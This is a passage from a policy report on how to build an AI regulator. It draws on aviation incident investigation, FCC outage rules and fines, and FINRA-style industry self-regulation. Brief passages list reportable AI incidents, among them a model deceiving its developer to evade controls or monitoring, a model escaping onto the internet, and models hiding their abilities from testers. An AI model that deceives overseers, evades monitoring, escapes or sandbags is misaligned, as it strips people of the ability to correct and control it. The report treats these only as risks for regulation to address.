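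Agencies can also issue interim rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. The law normally requires a good reason, such as an urgent danger. The FAA regularly uses a similar power to order repairs or new procedures for a particular aircraft. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in 2018, it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the 737 MAX's flight manual. The order did not name MCAS, the software involved. Before the Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later, the crew followed part of the procedure but could not turn the manual trim wheel at the speed they were flying. The FAA had acted quickly on a wrong assumption about what pilots could do, and its order may have made the aircraft seem safer than it was.

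Public comments can expose such assumptions if people with relevant experience write them, but a large number of comments is not useful in itself. The FCC received about 22 million on its 2017 net neutrality repeal, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One student had generated more than seven million of the fakes. For an AI test, comments from 20 biologists who had tried the method on real models would be more useful than millions of form letters. The regulator could pay biologists for this work and publish their criticisms, while keeping the test questions secret.

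The length of the comment period should depend on the decision. The regulator should use the full procedure to set the level of risk that the public must accept, because that decision involves a value judgment and should not change every few months. A new test for measuring that risk could go through a 30-day comment period. If a model shows a dangerous ability that no existing test covers, the regulator should be able to issue an interim rule at once, but the rule should lapse after 180 days unless the regulator has taken comments and confirmed it.

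## Incident reports, investigations and penalties

When no test covers a danger, a regulator often discovers it only after something has gone wrong. American airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages an aircraft. They must also report some narrow escapes, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Manufacturers generally must tell the FAA about certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of identifying them.

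### Investigators who cannot regulate

The president nominates the NTSB's five members for five-year terms. Its staff can demand records, test wreckage and hold public hearings, but the Board can only recommend changes. It asks the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA to take part in its investigations because they know the equipment best, and it keeps lawyers and insurers out. Courts may not use the Board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less to lose by helping.

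The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) started work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. Congress moved it out of the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The department writes safety rules and runs air traffic control, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes.

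The FAA made a serious mistake after a cargo door blew off a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972. The crew managed to land, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or repair it. Instead, the agency's head let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, ask airlines to modify the doors voluntarily. In March 1974 a cargo door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

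The NTSB says recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but the figure does not reflect delays, such as the ten years the FAA took to act on the advice about cargo-hold fires.

### A repair to 6,000 aircraft

The system can work very quickly once somebody identifies the fault. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue Flight 1230 suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected that intense solar radiation had disturbed a computer that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A software update had made the computer vulnerable, according to EASA (2026), the European regulator. The repair then went as follows:

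- On 28 November Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. The FAA gave American operators until just after midnight on Saturday night to fix the affected aircraft or stop flying them.
- By Saturday morning, 29 November, American Airlines had finished all 209 of its affected aircraft. JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 on the ground on Sunday afternoon, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.
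- On 1 December Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft worldwide still needed the work.
- On 5 January 2026 the FAA published the directive in the Federal Register and invited comments, more than five weeks after it took effect.
- Later in 2026 EASA consulted the public and issued a revised directive with alternative ways to comply.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that waiting for comments was impracticable because the fault could make an aircraft exceed its structural limits. The agency estimated the labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft. Many airlines only had to reinstall the previous version of the software. The fix was quick compared with the 29 days between the flight and the order, during which the aircraft kept flying while Airbus looked for the cause.

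### Ten warnings about one bearing

Five days after the JetBlue flight, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore off during take-off at Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed beyond the runway, and 15 people died. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks in a steel bearing in the mount that held the engine to the wing.

Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, first heard of a broken bearing in 2002. In 2007 a repair company found another, along with a crack in one of the two metal lugs around it. Boeing told the FAA this was "not a safety issue" because the second lug would hold if the first failed. It wrote to airlines in 2008 and 2011 recommending a better bearing, but the letters did not mention the cracked lug, and airlines did not have to follow them. UPS reviewed both letters and took no action. Funk (2026) reports in *UPS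 never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that UPS blames Boeing's incorrect assurance and that the NTSB might not publish its final report until early 2027.

Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that investigators found ten earlier failures. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA had received reports of four, but only two were reported to both. In 2014 the FAA let operators delay the first advanced inspection of parts that included the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The lug that cracked in 2007 had made 6,058 flights.

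The FAA has to find such cases among many harmless ones. Boeing sends it about 4,000 safety reports a year, and 50 to 100 of them lead to directives. An AI regulator that received every developer's incident reports would need staff to look for the same fault at different companies. Developers would have to report the raw facts as well as their own opinion of the danger.

### Confidential reports

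On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no way to warn other airlines.

The FAA responded by paying for a national confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them. NASA staff remove names and return the slip that identifies the reporter. Two experts read each report within three days and warn airlines or the FAA about urgent hazards. Other reports go into a public database. NASA (2017) counted 91,970 reports in 2016.

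Reporters get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold, which Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, sets out:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
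- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The system is good at uncovering honest mistakes and confusing procedures, but it does little for an engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a defect, because that engineer needs protection from dismissal. Congress gave such protection to airline workers in 2000 and to aircraft manufacturers' employees in 2020. NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one airport may only mean that pilots there have become more willing to report.

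### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39. No crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person from February 2009 until January 2025, when a collision over Washington killed 67 people.

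Regulation helped make flying safer, but nobody knows exactly how much. It also helped that jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, that simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and that airlines lose customers after a crash. Often a company invented the improvement and a regulator made everyone adopt it. For example, the engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Some airlines bought it voluntarily, and after the TWA crash the FAA required it on all large airliners.

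Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was still more than 30 times that in the safest group. Airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft, so the aircraft cannot explain much of this gap. Weak oversight probably explains some of it, along with poorer airports, training and maintenance.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Emergency powers are hardest to use before anyone knows the cause of an accident. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, national authorities acted in this order:

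- On 11 March China and then Indonesia grounded the aircraft. The FAA told other authorities that it was airworthy.
- On 12 March Singapore, Australia and Britain barred it, followed by the whole European Union. The FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding.
- On 13 March Canada acted, citing new satellite data that showed similarities between the two crashes. The United States followed a few hours later, citing the same data and evidence from the crash site.

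The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months. It had wanted evidence linking the crashes before it acted, while the other authorities thought two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were reason enough to act. Some FAA engineers agreed with the other authorities. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that one engineer's preliminary work suggested a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days, but managers never reviewed it because detailed flight data were missing.

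If that estimate was right and the risk was constant, three days of flying carried a 1.4 per cent chance of another crash (1 − 0.75^(3/60)). With 160 people aboard, that is an average of about two deaths, compared with three days of cancelled flights. The estimate was rough, but it shows why an agency should not wait for proof when a pause is short and the possible harm is large.

The FAA moved sooner after the UPS crash. Four days later, with the cause still unknown, it grounded every MD-11 because the same danger was "likely to exist" in others, according to Bloomberg's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025). It later extended the order to related models. Flights resumed in May 2026, but airlines first had to replace a structural part, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. The agency may have learned from 2019,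 although grounding a few dozen old cargo aircraft also caused far less disruption.

### Outage reports and fines at the FCC

Under rules from 2004, telephone companies must report large outages to the FCC. The usual threshold is an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 customers for half an hour. A company generally has two hours to send a short notice, three days for a first report and 30 days for a final one. The FCC uses the reports to spot trends but keeps them confidential because they could show an attacker where networks are weak.

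Unlike the NTSB, the FCC can punish the companies it investigates. Its staff examined a February 2024 failure at AT&T that blocked more than 92 million calls, including 25,000 to emergency services. They traced it to a mistake in a routine network change and referred the case to the FCC's enforcement staff. An agency that does both jobs can move quickly from finding to penalty, but a company that expects a fine will be careful about what it tells investigators. The FCC is also unlikely to conclude that its own rules caused an outage.

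The FCC often struggles to collect the penalties it imposes. The *Wall Street Journal* found in 2019 that the FCC had ordered makers of illegal automated calls to pay $208 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue to collect the money.

### Can an agency fine a company without a jury?

That weakness helped the FCC's fines survive a challenge in the Supreme Court. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most civil suits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he had a right to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled the old common-law claim of fraud.

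AT&T and Verizon then cited the decision to challenge the fines of $57 million and $47 million that the FCC had imposed on them in 2024 for failing to protect customers' location data. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine and another upheld Verizon's. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) contrasts FCC fines with the securities agency's penalties, which that agency could collect directly, for instance by taking part of a person's wages. An FCC fine is not binding until the company pays voluntarily or the Justice Department wins a new jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until then, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not hold it against the company in other proceedings.

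An AI regulator could therefore announce a fine without a jury, but it should not expect to collect one from an unwilling developer without offering a trial. It might argue that a duty to test models resembles no old common-law claim and therefore falls under an exception the Court has allowed for some regulatory cases. The Court said in *Jarkesy* that it would treat that exception with care, so Congress should not rely on the exception. Orders to stop using a model are less difficult because courts have traditionally granted such orders without juries.

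The FCC's arrangement also gives the Justice Department, which answers to the president, a veto over every contested fine. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring its own suits. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue as well, unless the federal government has already filed its own case.

### What AI developers would have to report

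In its June framework Anthropic would require developers to report four types of incident to the government within 15 days of discovering them:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious changes to them
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law covers
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

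California's SB 53 uses a similar list. A hypothetical theft from Alder, the invented chatbot developer, shows how much the details matter:

| | When Alder must report stolen weights | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the theft leads to death or injury | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Always | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
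| Anthropic, June | Always | 15 days | Rises with global revenue and repeat violations |

New York's RAISE Act also allows 72 hours to report an incident. California and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines under the RAISE Act reach $3 million for repeat violations.

California's condition is a mistake, because once stolen weights have hurt someone, it is too late for a useful warning. Anthropic's list has the same weakness in how it covers loss of control. If a model escaped onto the internet and its developer caught it before it hurt anyone, the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had also been deceptive in the way described. Such an escape is the AI equivalent of the United crew's near miss, and the FRONTIER Act rightly covers it.

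Fifteen days is too long for a first notice about a theft. Three days is more reasonable, with a fuller account after 30 days, as in the FCC's system. Anthropic would exempt the reports from public records laws, and under the FRONTIER Act the public would see only a yearly summary without company names. Secrecy makes sense until a weakness is fixed, but after that the public should see a full account that names the company, as it does after a plane crash.

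The bill also has no separate investigator. The Commerce official who receives the reports would also license the private evaluators, and might have to investigate a model that one of them had cleared. Congress should assign investigations to a small board with the NTSB's powers. Even after *Slaughter*, the board's members might keep some protection from dismissal.

### Whistleblowers and the size of fines

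A developer can delay a report or describe an incident as harmless, so the regulator also needs to hear from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing safety incidents. Anthropic's proposal would protect all employees and contractors who report in good faith, require anonymous internal channels, and ban contracts that forbid such reports. The ban matters because, until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. The FRONTIER Act's July text gives the public a confidential way to report incidents but does not protect employees who use it.

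A fine discourages concealment only if it is large compared with what the company gains by it. Suppose an honest report would delay Alder's next model and cost it $100 million, and the regulator has a one in four chance of discovering a cover-up. The fine would then have to exceed $400 million, since a quarter of that equals the gain. California's maximum of $1 million is far too small to deter the cover-up. A fine of $1 million a day would be large enough only if the cover-up lasted more than 400 days. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue on developers of general-purpose models. For Alder, with revenue of $12 billion, that is $360 million, which is close to enough.

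The regulator should impose heavy fines for hiding an incident and much lighter ones for an honest mistake that a developer promptly reports and repairs. The FAA offers airlines similar leniency, which Southwest abused in 2007 by admitting that it had missed fatigue inspections and then continuing to fly the aircraft. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. The AI regulator should therefore require proof of the repair before it reduces a fine.

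### Emergency halts

The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, but the Secretary's department would run it, and the courts could normally intervene only after a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

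The 45 days would cost Alder about $1.5 billion in revenue if the order covered all its products, which is too much to leave to one official. ARI proposes that an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and that a court uphold it only on substantial evidence. Three days may be too short to test a complicated model, but the government could ask for an extension before the tests were finished, and the order would stay in force for a limited period while the judge decided.

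The bill does include one valuable limit, which would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June, the government could not have used export controls for that purpose. An official could still give a different reason, such as a supply-chain risk, so a court would have to be willing to examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

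### Stolen weights

Suppose that on 1 March Alder's security staff notice an unusual transfer of data, and on 3 March they conclude that someone has copied the weights of its best model. With a full aviation-style system, the response might go like this:

- By 6 March Alder sends the regulator a short notice and keeps all its access records.
- On 7 March investigators arrive. Alder's engineers help them, as Boeing's would after a crash.
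- On 10 March they find that the thief used a flaw in a storage program. An analyst who handles confidential reports remembers that an engineer at Birch, the invented research laboratory, described odd behaviour in the same program in January.
- On 11 March the regulator orders every covered developer to disconnect or repair the program within 48 hours.
- In September the investigators publish their report, which also criticises the regulator for missing the January warning.

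This would probably prevent a second theft, but it would not bring back the weights already stolen. The regulator could only reduce the damage, for instance by helping software companies fix flaws that the model can exploit and asking firms that make DNA to check orders more carefully. Those measures work best if they start within days, which is another reason for a short deadline.

An AI incident may also leave less evidence than a crash. Airliners carry recorders built to survive fire and water, but an AI developer may delete its records of conversations after a few weeks, and it will have no records from a stolen model running on a private computer. The law should require developers to preserve relevant records once they suspect an incident, with strict limits on who may read users' conversations. AI investigators would have one advantage over aviation investigators, because they could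 run a saved copy of the model thousands of times under slightly different conditions.

Causes will be harder to agree on. If a man with a chatbot, two textbooks and some training makes a pathogen, he might have managed without the chatbot. Suppose trials show that 2 per cent of similar people succeed without the chatbot and 5 per cent with it. The chatbot then accounts for (5 − 2)/5, or 60 per cent, of successes among people who use it, but no experiment can settle whether this man would have failed without it. An investigator can still recommend a better safeguard on that evidence. A jury would find it much harder to decide on a fine for the harm, so penalties should mainly be for things a court can establish, such as a skipped test, a false statement or a late report.

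Aviation became safer by learning from thousands of crashes and near misses, most of which killed relatively few people. Society may not get many chances to learn from engineered pandemics. For the worst AI risks, the regulator will have to learn mostly from near misses and failed safeguards, so it should require reports of them even when nobody was hurt.

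## New agency, office in a department or supervised industry body

A law that requires incident reports must specify who receives them. Congress could create a new commission, give the work to an office in the Commerce Department, supervise a private body funded by AI companies, or leave AI to the agencies that already regulate medical devices, banks and aircraft.

### A new commission

Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, outlined a five-member body with a chair. Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, under President Obama. His commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules under the ordinary procedure and impose civil penalties, subject to court review. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He prefers five members to a single head because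 a group deliberates more and hears more points of view. He leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it.

He accepts that Congress probably cannot protect the commissioners from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and suggests that the president might publicly promise to dismiss them only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, and it would not bind the next president. A commission would still have one advantage over a single official, because a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent. That advantage disappears if the president leaves the other party's seats empty.

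Thomas objects that a new agency is the hardest form to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Once a law passes, how soon the agency opens depends heavily on how many existing staff it can take over. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, three months after its law passed, because it inherited the regulatory staff of the old Atomic Energy Commission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year and drew many of its first employees from the banking regulators. An AI commission could absorb CAISI, but CAISI's staff is tiny by comparison.

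### An office in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already has offices, testers and agreements with developers. The FAA shows that an office inside a department can be a strong regulator, but Congress would have to write a fixed-term leader and separate personnel system like the FAA's into the law for an AI office to have them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives its emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, who has many other duties.

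The usual objection to Commerce is that it exists to help American business. Thomas thinks this matters less than it used to, since the president now controls all the possible supervisors and their attitudes will follow the party in power. He is partly right, but a department's habits also affect the many small decisions that no president hears about. The Commerce Secretary also controls exports of AI models and chips, so a developer disputing a safety test with the department would know that the same official could block its sales abroad.

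CAISI's parent, NIST, writes technical standards and does not regulate anyone, which makes companies more willing to share information with it. Thomas would therefore split CAISI. The people who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would form the new regulator, still inside Commerce. Those who develop standards, work with other countries and assess foreign models would stay at NIST. The split would make sense if CAISI first hired many more people. Otherwise, both halves would be too small to do their work.

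### How FINRA works

Most plans for a private AI regulator start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the non-profit corporation that regulates American securities brokers. The law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can lose its whole business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms with over 600,000 brokers. Its members fund it through charges based on their revenue, staff and trading, and it takes no money from Congress.

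FINRA's employees inspect the firms and can seek fines, suspensions or expulsion. A firm that disputes a charge gets a hearing inside FINRA and can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

The SEC, a government agency, also reviews FINRA's rules. After publishing a proposed rule, it normally has 45 days to decide on it, and can take up to 240. The FAA typically takes about two and a half years to make a rule, including drafting. Routine FINRA changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists ten notices and orders between 15 October and 23 November 2026, six of which cover changes that took effect immediately. Most concerned details such as price limits for overnight trading.

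People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on FINRA's board. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry, matching a FINRA press release. FINRA's website now lists 11 public governors, 10 from industry and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, and the board appoints the rest.

Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage, but they may have had one in the past. Current public governors include a former finance chief of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley. Such people know what to ask, but may also see problems the way brokers do. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, from an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued that the industry could exert substantial control even when public governors outnumbered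 industry governors 13 to 10.

The public majority resulted from a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many of the largest Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police the market properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC's order required substantial representation from outside the industry.

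Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA filed a proposal on 2 November under which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. A full board of 20 would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when the NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now decide whom to charge. The SEC took comments until 4 December. Whatever the SEC decides, an AI statute should require an independent majority, so that the industry cannot later persuade a friendly supervisor to remove it.

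### The White House plan

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Google put forward a similar plan in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed his own in July and said he wanted the body running before the end of the year. The idea suited an administration that wanted some control over new models but no licensing agency. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, had just ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

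The Trump administration's version of a supervised industry body would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was reviewing it in July. AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would set safety standards together. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

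By late August the plan had stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation in the preceding weeks, and Hess (2026) also described the lack of progress in *US still pinning down AI approach*. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies. By early December the White House had not announced an industry regulator, and it was unclear whether officials were still working on one.

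An executive order could not have made membership compulsory. Thomas suggests that a president could start with a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can shield companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from developers that follow the body's standards. This would influence companies that want federal contracts, but a developer that doesn't need them could still leave.

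### Thomas's design for AI

Thomas would have the developers jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company owns a seat. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove a governor. A new governor would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

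Thomas wants the double majority to produce independent governors whom the companies respect, but it would also let the companies keep out anyone they feared. If the board had seven independent governors and five from industry, three industry governors could reject every candidate for an empty independent seat. Once three independent governors had left, industry would have five votes to four. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes Richard Ketchum, who ran FINRA in 2010, on why most of a board should not have to worry about whether the members will re-elect them. An AI law could reduce the danger by letting departing governors stay until the board agrees on successors.

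An industry body also has little reason to write more rules than the law demands. Thomas would therefore combine two powers that federal agencies already have. The energy regulator can order the private body that sets reliability standards for the power grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself if the proposal is poor. The SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules. An AI supervisor could request a rule on a subject such as models that hide their abilities from testers, and set a deadline. If the industry's draft was late or inadequate, the supervisor could issue its own rule. The supervisor would have to take public comments on the request and give reasons, and its changes could not go beyond the subjects listed in the statute.

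Suppose the body's examiners decide that Alder, the fictional chatbot developer, skipped a required test. They would first try to agree on a remedy with Alder. If that failed, Alder would get a formal hearing and could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court. The body would mostly impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing. The supervisor would keep its own power to punish Alder and would handle suspensions and large fines.

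Thomas would also have each developer name safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the board. The officers might need a licence from the body to approve test results. An officer could lose the licence for signing a false report, but could take it to another employer after refusing to sign one. Boeing's certification staff had no such protection when they worked on the 737 MAX. The charge on computing providers would fund the body.

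### Would a private board resist politicians?

The *Slaughter* ruling has made a supervised industry body more attractive, because a president can fire any federal commissioner who regulates AI but not the governors of a private non-profit. Thomas treats such a body as the best remaining way to keep AI rules from changing with every election.

The protection is incomplete because the government must supervise the body. Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that every current proposal leaves final authority with a federal official whom the president can dismiss. Under Thomas's plan, that official would approve the rules and the budget, hear appeals and be able to punish developers directly. A president who disliked Alder could tell the official to suspend its model, even if the board disagreed. A private board would mainly protect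 the earlier stages, when staff design tests and record the results. That record could embarrass a president who ignored it and help a developer in court.

The government could also turn a private board into a public one by accident. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as government officers, even though Congress had set up the board as a non-profit to inspect auditors. The Court distinguished it from private self-regulatory organisations because the government had created it and appointed its members. Thomas suggests that the AI statute could name the first independent governors, which would be convenient but would help a challenger argue that they too were officials whom the president may fire.

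### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and trust

FINRA's large membership protects it in a way an AI body could not copy. No single brokerage among its 3,000 matters much to its budget, and small firms elect their own governors. An AI body might have five or six members who all know one another and share an interest in cheaper tests. They also compete, which Thomas thinks will make each want strict enforcement against the others.

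A supervised industry body might also hurt newcomers. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, argued that FINRA's rules had played a key part in the decline of small brokerages, and that FINRA lacked the openness and fair procedures people expect of a regulator. InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018) reported calls for FINRA to open its board meetings, which FINRA summarised afterwards in a video. An AI law should apply open-records and open-meeting rules to the body, with exceptions for dangerous technical details.

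Those exceptions might be large. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no FINRA inspection has produced information that was a national security asset. An AI evaluator would quickly produce such information, and its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Private organisations can guard such secrets, as contractors and universities have done for decades while running America's nuclear weapons laboratories. But those laboratories have elaborate government security, and an AI body would need something similar before it ran its first test.

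According to the same article, allies in Europe and Asia would probably not accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. Americans might not trust it either if it tested only for dangers that companies and security agencies worry about. A Commerce Department office would face some of the same suspicion abroad, because the department also promotes American exports.

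Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, suggests copying the boards that write accounting standards. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973. A new board replaced it in 2001, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation. Since 2009 securities regulators from several countries have been able to veto appointments to the organisation, but they do not write the standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions require. An AI board on this pattern might win more trust abroad, although accountants took 28 years to move from the first committee to an independent board. Good standards also do not guarantee honest audits. Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001.

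Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, draws a similar lesson from banking in *Financial Crises Teach Us*. He would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight.

### How self-regulation drifted towards the government

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how private regulators of the securities business lost much of the freedom they once had. A 1934 law largely left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1938, Congress extended this approach to brokers outside the exchanges.

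The exchanges and the NASD did not police their members well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules. The SEC also learned to get what it wanted through informal pressure. This process, which Cato calls the federalisation of self-regulation, is still going on. Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes a November plan to give the SEC direct control of a database of stock and options trades that the exchanges and FINRA built on its orders.

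Cato expects an AI body to develop as FINRA did. A private body with little supervision can exclude a company from the market without answering to the public, while one with a lot of supervision acquires the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The warning is fair, but the shift took decades, and FINRA can still change routine rules faster than the FAA can. FINRA's history also suggests that Congress can give a private body too much freedom at first and correct the mistake later, though that would be risky with models that could help someone start a pandemic.

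### Constitutional limits

Congress may not give a private group unsupervised power over its competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal agency could approve or change them.

The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the companies' rate. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too vague a power and that the FCC had then handed that power to the non-profit. The Court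 rejected both arguments 6–3, holding that the non-profit only advises and that the FCC makes the decision.

In practice, the FCC rarely changes the estimate, and the rate takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The ruling therefore seems to allow private experts a large role. An AI body could probably design and run tests and recommend a result, with a public official free to disagree. A similar deadline might also work for minor test updates, though the Court has not considered one for safety rules.

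Punishment is harder to delegate to an industry body. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast internal procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would put Alpine out of business. An AI body that blocked a model for months would have a similar effect on a small developer. The government would have to review the decision before it took effect, so private enforcement would save little time in an emergency.

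The private authority that regulates horse racing has run into similar trouble. A 2020 law let it write safety rules for the FTC to approve. An appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules, and Congress then gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rule-writing system but found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. Two other appeals courts had ruled more favourably for the authority, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. An AI law should give the supervisor full power to change rules and decide penalties from the start.

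### Leaving AI to existing agencies

Many uses of AI already have a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and banking regulators can examine how a bank decides on loans. Their staff know the harm a mistake can do in a hospital or a bank, and they can act under laws that courts have interpreted for decades. If AI were left to these regulators, a company that makes one medical product would not have to deal with a second regulator. Britain chose this approach in 2023, asking regulators such as Ofcom to apply common principles in their own fields.

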